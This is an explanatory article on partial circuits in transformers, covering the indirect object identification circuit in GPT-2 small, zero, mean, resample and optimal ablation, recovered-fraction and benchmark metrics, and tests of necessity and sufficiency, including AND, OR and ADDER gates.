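# Partial circuits in transformers: distributed computation, redundancy, necessity and sufficiency

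## Circuits, components and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by analysing its internal computation. On language models, most of this work studies transformers, the kind of network behind GPT and nearly every other current text generator. Researchers often explain a transformer's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small set of the model's parts that, according to the researchers, produces one particular behaviour, such as finishing a certain type of sentence correctly. Published circuits are often partial. Some reproduce only a share of the behaviour, and some reproduce nearly all of it while other parts of the model could have done the same job.

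### The residual stream

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit gives a token a higher predicted probability of coming next. For each token in the text, the model holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned representation of the token and its position. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. All layers communicate through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own.

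Two kinds of block do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it gives each token so far a weight, and copies a transformed version of what stands at the heavily weighted tokens to the position it is working on. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network with one hidden layer) works on each position separately. If x is the stream as it enters a layer with twelve heads, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

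x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

where each h is a head, m is the MLP block and x″ is what the next layer receives. The usual presentation treats the heads of a layer as pieces of one joint operation. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, which is what allows researchers to treat each head as a unit on its own. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream for all later layers, unless a later component adds the negative of it.

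Each component takes as input the sum of everything before it, so the model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are the components. An edge runs from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the examples below, has about 32,000 such edges. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran a search algorithm over these edges for a task in which the model must produce a number larger than the one in the prompt. The algorithm kept 68 edges.

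A circuit is a subset of a model's nodes or edges that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the model. The choice between nodes and edges matters in practice because changing a node's output changes the input to every later component, while changing an edge changes the input to only one.

### The running example: indirect object identification

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should end in "Mary". Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing sentences of this form, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to find how GPT-2 small does it. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. A three-step procedure is enough to get the answer:

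1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one, measures success. Over 100,000 prompts, the whole model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model still gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%, because other words also receive some of the probability.

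Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logit differences suit the way a transformer works better than probabilities do. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the logit difference by an amount mostly independent of what the other components have added. The effect on probability depends on its starting value, so the same two-logit increase can add one percentage point or forty. The logit difference also ignores any component that raises both names equally, so it isolates the choice between Mary and John from whether a name should come next. One weakness is that a change that only damages the model's preference for the wrong name will look like an improvement.

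Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking for the heads that affect them directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
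| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
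| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Copy the name to the output if the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

The counts for Duplicate Token and Induction Heads include three that Wang and colleagues label "fuzzy" because their attention is less sharply focused. The S in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. The S-Inhibition Heads mostly transmit the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, and the Name Mover Heads then avoid attending to that position, whatever name is there.

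Strictly, the circuit consists of heads at particular token positions, since a head that matters at the second "John" may do nothing relevant elsewhere. These make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The circuit contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running normally throughout, so "everything outside the circuit" means every other head-position pair.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019, is still a common test bed in 2026. It has 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer and about 124 million parameters, which makes it tiny beside current systems. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning policy to prune the model's graph down to circuits. *IBCircuit* (2026) treats GPT-2 small as the classical model for such studies and tests on IOI. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as the small baseline next to models of three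 and four billion parameters. The model is small enough to test thoroughly. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of its 14 most influential heads on IOI, using 2,048 prompt pairs for each subset.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

Researchers study what a component contributes by intervening on it and measuring how the model's output changes. They usually use a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is nearly identical but changed so that the right answer differs or disappears. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and store each component's output, then run it on the corrupted prompt, replacing one component's output with the stored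 one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carried information about the difference between the prompts that affects the answer.

A circuit found by patching may leave out components that carry information the two prompts share, so the choice of corrupted prompt affects what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions for the IOI sentence. Swapping in a different name traces where the model represents the names themselves. Exchanging the positions of John and Mary, with John still the giver, shows what depends on the names' positions in the sentence. Using three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", removes the repetition, so there is no longer a single right answer.

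Adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words is a cruder and riskier corruption. Zhang and Nanda found that noise made a first-layer head that helps with IOI appear harmful. They suspect that the noise puts the model in a state unlike any that real text produces, and that the head stops working normally because it receives the noised embeddings directly.

### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that removes its information. Three replacements are in common use.

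Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with its average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on one other prompt. For example, the output of a Name Mover Head at the end of the example sentence carries roughly two pieces of information: that a name comes next, and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation over prompts with other names removes which name it is but keeps the information that a name comes next, since that is true of every prompt in the average. Resample ablation using the prompt about Gary, Nora and Naomi also keeps that information, but it can introduce a particular wrong name.

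Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant. In practice, zero ablation also gave them noisy results. Their reference set kept the IOI templates but used three unrelated names in each sentence. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the task depends on. They averaged separately within each template to preserve a head's grammatical information about each position.

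Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they only want to know how it picks the right name. Neither choice is wrong, but the two can yield different circuits for the same prompts.

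With an ablation fixed, one can score any set of components. For a set S, let F(S) be the average logit difference over the IOI prompts when the components in S run normally and all others are ablated:

F(S) = average of [logit of right name − logit of repeated name], with everything outside S ablated

With nothing ablated, the whole model M has F(M) = 3.56. F is 0.46 lower for the 26-head circuit, which is why Wang and colleagues say the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

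### Few components or many

Work on circuits draws on two pictures of how a transformer produces a behaviour. In the first, a few components produce it while the rest of the model does other things. The circuit of 68 edges out of 32,000 fits this picture well. In the second, many components each contribute a little, and no small subset produces most of the result. Heimersheim and Nanda lean somewhat towards this second picture when they warn that many components generally contribute to a model's performance, with no single decisive one.

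A behaviour can be concentrated in a few components, spread across many, or anywhere in between. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a curve of performance recovered against circuit size, where recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. A steep early rise means that the computation is concentrated, while a slow rise means that it is spread out or that the ablation makes it look so.

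Ablation can overstate a component's importance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement value does harm. It deletes information that later components needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, so that later components respond as if to a different prompt or enter a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement for each component that raises the loss least. On IOI, the loss with this constant was, for the median head or MLP block, 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation, and 31.7% of the loss under the kind of mean ablation that Wang and colleagues used. For a typical component, then, more than two thirds of the damage measured by these other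 methods came from the inserted value rather than from the information removed.

Spoofing makes circuits look bigger than they need to be. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Setting even an irrelevant component to zero can disturb later components that matter, because they all take their input from the same residual stream.

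Ablation can also understate importance, especially when the experimenter removes one component at a time. If two heads can each do a job, removing either leaves the output intact, so both look dispensable. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the table are an example. The MLP blocks of GPT-2 small are a less clear case. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well on IOI after they ablated any single MLP block other than the one in the first layer, but could no longer do the task after they ablated all the later blocks together. Several blocks may each be able to supply what is needed, or each may supply a small part of it, and the single ablations do not distinguish between these possibilities. Wang and colleagues left the question to future work. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, lists it among possible follow-up projects and calls it "quite broad and hard".

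## What a recovered percentage measures

Papers on circuits usually report how much of a behaviour the circuit recovers, as a percentage. For a circuit C and the whole model M, the simplest version is

recovered fraction = F(C) / F(M)

For the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found, F(C) is 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, or 87%. (Their paper contains another 87%, which is unrelated. It comes from a greedy search for heads whose removal makes the circuit and the model disagree, which found a disagreement of 3.09.)

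Many researchers also subtract the score of the fully ablated model, written F(∅), from both halves of the ratio:

adjusted fraction = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The adjustment matters when the fully ablated model has a nonzero score. Suppose the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt in which the other name is correct. The whole model scores 3, and the fully ablated model scores −3 because it has only the corrupted prompt's information. A circuit that scores 0 recovers 0% by the plain ratio and 50% by the adjusted one. Wang and colleagues instead used average values from prompts with three unrelated names. The fully ablated model should then score near zero, so the two percentages should roughly agree.

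The baseline depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that the language model Pythia 2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left roughly 33% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. Resample ablation left 0%, because the replacement always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. If the whole model were always right, a circuit with 50% accuracy would have an adjusted score of 25% against the 33% baseline and 50% against the 0% baseline.

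### Why 87% is not a share of the mechanism

A recovered percentage measures a circuit's net effect on the logit difference, so a circuit that recovers 87% can contain more or less than 87% of whatever produces the behaviour. Suppose the components that favour the right answer add 5 to the logit difference and the components that oppose it subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit that omits 2 units of support and all 2 units of opposition still scores 3, so it recovers 100% while leaving out 4 of the 7 units of activity. A circuit that omits only 1 unit of support scores 2 and recovers 67%, although it contains 6 of the 7 units. A circuit that omits only the opposition scores 5 and recovers 167%.

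GPT-2 small has components of both kinds, including Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a smaller one that left out these heads, the Backup Name Mover Heads and a few others. The smaller circuit's score differed from the whole model's by about 0.1, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, so the less complete circuit is better if judged by that gap alone.

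The order of averaging also changes the percentage. Take two prompts on which the circuit scores the same and the model does not:

| | Whole model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 80% or 125% |

Dividing the average scores gives 80%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Neither figure shows that the circuit in this example reproduces none of the difference between the prompts.

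Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher. A few prompts can also distort an average of percentages, because the model's logit difference is sometimes close to zero. If the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 0.01 in the model and 2 in the circuit, the percentage for that prompt is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

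### How the test changes the score

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make six choices, which Miller and colleagues set out as follows.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLP blocks; a head's separate inputs; neurons; learned features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, or noise |
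| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupted values in a clean run, or clean values in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit or its complement |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two used the same method. Some differences that seem harmless affect what is measured. Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring clean values inside it. Both tests compare the output with the whole model's. But restoring a clean value also passes clean information to later components outside the circuit, which can then help with the task. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

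Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections between heads but had tested by ablating heads. Ablating edges gave a substantially higher score, even though it also cuts unlisted connections between members of the circuit. Most likely, some of these connections were lowering the score. When edges were ablated at the specified token positions, median recovery across prompts was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues call this concerning because this version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

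Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ablating at every position, instead of following the positions in the circuit, consistently lowered the score. Wang and colleagues had computed the mean from about seven prompts per template, and the recovered percentage rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more.

The result also depends on which name comes first. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, counting the missing "Mary" at the end. Putting John first in the opening clause makes it BABA. The circuit consistently recovered a higher percentage on BABA prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines the wider question of whether examples of one task rely on different mechanisms. Results also varied between individual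 IOI prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a small spread, because an average near 100% can result from combining prompts far above 100% with prompts far below it. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Like the IOI circuit, the Docstring circuit scores differently depending on how it is tested. A four-layer model uses this circuit to fill in variable names in the documentation of a Python function. The researchers who discovered it used resample ablation on nodes. When Miller and colleagues retested it on edges, it did far better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, so its discoverers might have trusted it more or less had they picked a different test.

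### Does the ablation define the task?

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so a changed score could mean a bad circuit or a bad test. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

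One edge in this model runs from the input to the only attention head in use, which reads only each token's position from it. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another prompt, but the positions are the same in every prompt, so the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes the position information, and the program fails. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

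Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit when they tested three search algorithms on this model. The algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, and failed to recover the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the reference circuit and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

This is good evidence for their conclusion that a set of prompts does not by itself determine the best circuit. Someone also has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the corrupted prompt raises the same issue. If the corruption swaps one name in an IOI sentence for a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

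The conclusion explains less of the IOI results. An average over seven prompts and an average over a hundred estimate the same quantity, so it would be odd to say that they define different tasks. The smaller sample probably just leaves traces of particular names in the mean. The order of averaging does not change the model's computation. Researchers also cannot make every choice freely, since Miller and colleagues themselves say that a circuit specified as edges needs a test on edges, at the positions it specifies. The ablation partly defines the task in the sense that it determines which information counts as background. Some of the remaining variation in the scores is ordinary measurement error, and some comes from testing a claim that the researchers did not make.

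In practice, scores from different papers are still hard to compare because each paper's code has its own ablation built in. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, cites Miller and colleagues for the point that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

### Optimal ablation

If much of the trouble comes from the replacement value, one remedy is to choose that value by a rule. Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done without a component. Their answer, optimal ablation, uses the least harmful constant:

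a\* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model and the whole model

Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, is used to find the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower one. A random replacement's average loss is the average over all the constants it might produce, which cannot be lower than the loss for the best of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the prompt, so any loss beyond that of the best constant comes from the value they insert. But a matched corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so it may leave some useful information in place.

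The choice of values that replace the ablated edges has a large effect on how well a small circuit appears to work. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with values from a matched prompt, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand also did better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built one, whereas under the other methods, a search found circuits with fewer edges and 84 to 85% less loss. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since a circuit based on close study of the model probably contains the important parts. The argument is reasonable but a little circular, because a faithfulness score is supposed to help establish how good the hand-built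 circuit is.

Optimal ablation gives a principled answer to Li and Janson's question, but it does not determine which information belongs to the task. Like a mean, the constant can still supply information that the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The method also takes a lot of compute because every candidate circuit needs its own constants, and Mueller and colleagues found the running time impractical for larger models.

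### Accuracy, logit difference, KL divergence and loss

So far the score has mostly been a logit difference. Other metrics can give the same circuit a very different percentage.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer scores highest. It is easy to understand, but it ignores the margin. If a circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.1 on every prompt, the correct name would still score higher than the other name every time. When the two logits are nearly equal, a very small change in either can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

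The logit difference measures the margin between only two tokens. Suppose that on some prompt the whole model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, while the circuit gives "Mary" 91% and "John" 2.6%. In both cases "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John", so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. But its predictions are quite different, because it gives all other words a combined probability of 6.4%, compared with 49.6% in the whole model.

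Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, would register the change. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, over the whole vocabulary, and equals zero only when the two are identical. In this example it is about 0.70. Khadka turns it into a recovered fraction:

f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(all edges cut)

This score cannot rise above 100%, so a circuit is penalised for favouring the right answer more strongly than the model does. But the score mixes the behaviour under study with everything else the model predicts at that point. A circuit can choose perfectly between Mary and John and still score badly because it gives the wrong probability to "the". It can also score well despite an error on the two names if most of the probability is on other tokens.

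Researchers also use the share of loss recovered, where the loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right next token a lower probability. This share is the improvement from the fully ablated model to the circuit, divided by the improvement from the fully ablated model to the whole model. A destructive ablation inflates it. Suppose the whole model's loss is 3 and the circuit's is 4. If zero ablation of everything raises the loss to 13, the circuit recovers 9 of 10 points, or 90%. If mean ablation raises it only to 5, the same circuit loss recovers 1 of 2 points, or 50%. A circuit can also score higher by predicting the right token more accurately than the model it is supposed to explain. Li and Janson avoid this by measuring loss against the whole model's own predictions.

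The metric affects which circuit researchers find. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They extracted two kinds of circuit from the same models, one chosen mainly for its accuracy after ablation and the other chosen to stay within a fixed loss budget. They argue that a claim about a circuit means little unless it states how the researchers extracted it.

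### Scoring a range of circuit sizes

A single percentage also depends on how large the researcher allowed the circuit to become. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, which Mueller and colleagues created to compare methods for finding circuits, deals with this by testing many sizes. A typical method gives every edge an importance score. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of edges, then 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on up to the whole model, and computes the adjusted fraction f each time. This produces a curve of f against k, the proportion of edges kept. Two numbers summarise the curve:

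CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

Mueller and colleagues introduced two metrics because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" both for finding components that help with the task and for finding circuits that match the model, sometimes in the same study. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that achieve the first aim. For the second, they use the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is lower when the circuits match the model more closely and is ideally zero.

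Both areas give every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so circuits that contain more than half the model get half the weight, and very small circuits have little effect. For example, if a method's circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 1% of the edges and everything with 1% or more, its CMD would be only about 0.01.

The latest official comparison is from November 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. The table shows some of the results for IOI on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 (half a billion parameters).

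| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen CMD | Qwen CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based estimate (the strongest earlier method) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Filter for edges with stable effects | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Scores for whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Randomly chosen edges have a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 small and 0.72 on Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best one seems to depend on the metric. Path scoring did well on one model and barely better than chance on the other. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best CMD for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 0.18.

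Most of the CPR values in the table are well above 1, and the highest in the competition report is 3.20, for the gradient-based estimate on the model Gemma 2. Averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits preferred the right answer about three times as strongly as the whole model did. Leaving out the components that oppose the answer can produce a high CPR, which is the cancellation problem again. The same method has a CMD of 0.04 on the same model and task. A curve that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1, so the two scores must have come from circuits that kept different edges.

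Newer methods have improved only slightly on earlier ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 models and the second-best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR comparable to those of gradient-based methods across four model families.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a weakness of CMD. A method that correctly identifies strong opposing components will include them in the circuit because their effects are large. Including them lowers f, so the method can get a worse CMD even though it identified the components correctly.

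Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to carry out IOI with a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. A perfect score on this test is 1, and guessing should average 0.5. Patching each edge in turn and measuring the exact effect scored 0.28, the worst result of any method and below the 0.44 for random scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the same procedure had a CMD of 0.02, the best of all the methods in their original comparison. The models are different, and Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this slow procedure, which may have hurt it. They also mention a more basic problem, which is that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

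## Necessary and sufficient sets of components

A circuit's score when it runs alone does not show whether the model depends on it, because the rest of the model might do just as well without it. That takes a second measurement. In terms of F, the score of a set of components with all others ablated, and with M∖C for the complement of a circuit C:

C is sufficient if F(C) ≈ F(M)

C is necessary if F(M∖C) ≈ F(∅)

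A circuit is sufficient if it can perform the whole task with the rest of the model ablated, and necessary if ablating only the circuit removes all of the model's performance on the task.

Researchers often use "necessary" more loosely. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the heads that GPT-2 Medium uses to finish syllogisms such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are". They count a circuit as necessary if mean-ablating its heads lowers performance. By that definition, a set of heads is necessary even if it accounts for only a tenth of the score.

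Keeping only C is the same experiment as removing its complement, M∖C, so the strict definitions of sufficiency for C and necessity for M∖C both depend on F(C). C is sufficient if F(C) ≈ F(M), and M∖C is necessary if F(C) ≈ F(∅). When every score is near one of these two values, C is therefore sufficient exactly when M∖C is not necessary.

Many scores fall in between. The IOI circuit recovers 87%, so it is insufficient under a 95% threshold, but its complement is far from necessary in the strict sense because ablating it lowers the score by only 13%. Under the looser definition, the complement is necessary and the equivalence holds again. The equivalence also requires the same ablation throughout, and it doesn't establish whether C itself is necessary, which depends on F(M∖C).

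### Noising and denoising

Patching activations between a clean and a corrupted prompt can test whether components are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. In noising, researchers replace activations in a clean run with those from a corrupted run. If the behaviour disappears, the replaced activations were necessary to maintain it. In denoising, they restore clean activations in a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the restored activations were sufficient to recover it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

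Judea Pearl's definitions of necessary and sufficient causation, which *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* applies to ecology, match the two directions. Let X = 1 if a component has its clean value and Y = 1 if the behaviour occurs:

probability of necessity = P(Y would be 0 if X were 0, given that X = 1 and Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y would be 1 if X were 1, given that X = 0 and Y = 0)

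Noising starts from a run in which the behaviour occurs, and denoising from a run in which it does not.

Denoising a set of components C and noising its complement can give very different scores. When researchers denoise C, the restored clean values also reach later components outside C, which recompute their outputs from them. When they noise the complement, C receives corrupted values from the components outside it.

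Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by producing a high logit for "Prize". If researchers run the model on random words and paste in the neuron's clean output, the one it had on "Nobel Peace", the model predicts "Prize" again, so the neuron looks sufficient. But if they ablate everything except the neuron and let it compute its own output, it receives no information about either word and the prediction fails. The clean output had been computed using the head and the embeddings.

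A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies what Heimersheim and Nanda call a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that together carry all the relevant information. In their example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. Noising shows that the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean.

### A model with two components

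Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and neither affects the other. Recomputing one after corrupting the other therefore makes no difference. Each outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when corrupted. In every row of the table, the model scores 1 with both components running and 0 with neither.

| Output | Score with only A kept | Score with only A removed |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
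| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |

Under OR, A is sufficient but not necessary. Under AND, it is necessary but not sufficient. It is both only when it does everything.

The same pair of measurements works as a diagnostic for a circuit of any size. Let "keep" be the circuit's adjusted fraction and "remove" the same fraction for its complement, which is what survives without the circuit:

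remove = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If every component simply adds its own amount to the score, each amount appears in exactly one of the two measurements, so keep + remove = 1. A total above 1 means that the circuit and its complement can do some of the same work, and a total below 1 means that they depend on each other. The total is 2 for the OR model, 0 for the AND model and 1 for the others. Suppose a circuit keeps 87% of the score. If the model still has 13% without it, the contributions are additive. If the model still has 60%, the total is 1.47, and other components can do much of what the circuit does.

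Different structures can give the same pair of numbers. If A alone decides the answer on half of the prompts and B alone on the other half, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as when both contribute equally to every answer. A mixture of half OR prompts and half AND prompts also gives 0.5 and 0.5. Scores for individual prompts would distinguish these three cases.

Tests on single components can miss a component's role even without averaging. Suppose three components, A, B and C, vote, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Keeping only A gives 0 and removing only A gives 1, the same results as for a component with no role. This also happens if the output is "(A and B) or C". The philosopher J. L. Mackie called a cause like this an INUS condition, which *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* defines as an "Insufficient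 but Non-redundant part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition". A and B together are sufficient, and the pair fails without A, but C makes the pair unnecessary. Only tests on sets such as {A, C} would show that A matters.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, group the edges of a transformer into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Each gate consists of a receiving component and the edges that feed it. An AND gate needs all of those edges, an OR gate needs only one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

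They derive two corollaries. The first is that noising can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. This is because corrupting one input to an OR gate leaves the score at 1, and restoring one input to an AND gate leaves it at 0 (see the table above).

The second corollary is that a search for the smallest circuit that passes either test can miss part of the mechanism. In a model whose output is (A₁ and A₂) + (A₃ or A₄), the smallest circuit that fully matches the model contains A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. (Chen and colleagues call this second property completeness, but by the definitions used here it is necessity.) Each circuit leaves out one of the four inputs.

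Most methods for finding circuits use noising, and Chen and colleagues explain how three common types handle an OR gate with two inputs:

- Greedy search, such as the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output. It corrupts one edge at a time and discards the edge for good if the output barely changes. The first input it tests makes no difference and goes. The other is now the only one left, so it stays. The order of the search decides which one appears in the circuit.
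- Gradient-based methods estimate each edge's effect with all other edges clean. Each input has a working partner at that moment, so both estimates are close to zero and neither input makes it into the circuit.
- Mask learning trains a weight for every edge while penalising large circuits. The circuit needs one of the inputs to match the model, and the other only adds to the penalty. Which one survives depends on the starting weights.

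Chen and colleagues checked this on a one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which outputs 1 unless ablated. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if x is the sum of the heads' outputs, ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate. All three types of method behaved as predicted. When neither head is ablated, x is 2. The OR formula is flat around that value, so its gradient is zero and gradient-based methods miss both heads.

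To recover the missing edges, Chen and colleagues run the search with both noising and denoising. They label edges that only noising finds as AND edges, those that only denoising finds as OR edges, and those that both find as ADDER edges. This works only if the two resulting circuits are about the same size. If one is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the smaller one leaves out, and the method will mislabel them.

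An experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small measured how much KL divergence changed after removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. These results match the labels partly because of how the labels were assigned, since an edge counts as OR partly because noising it alone did little. The comparison between removing one edge and removing two is more informative.

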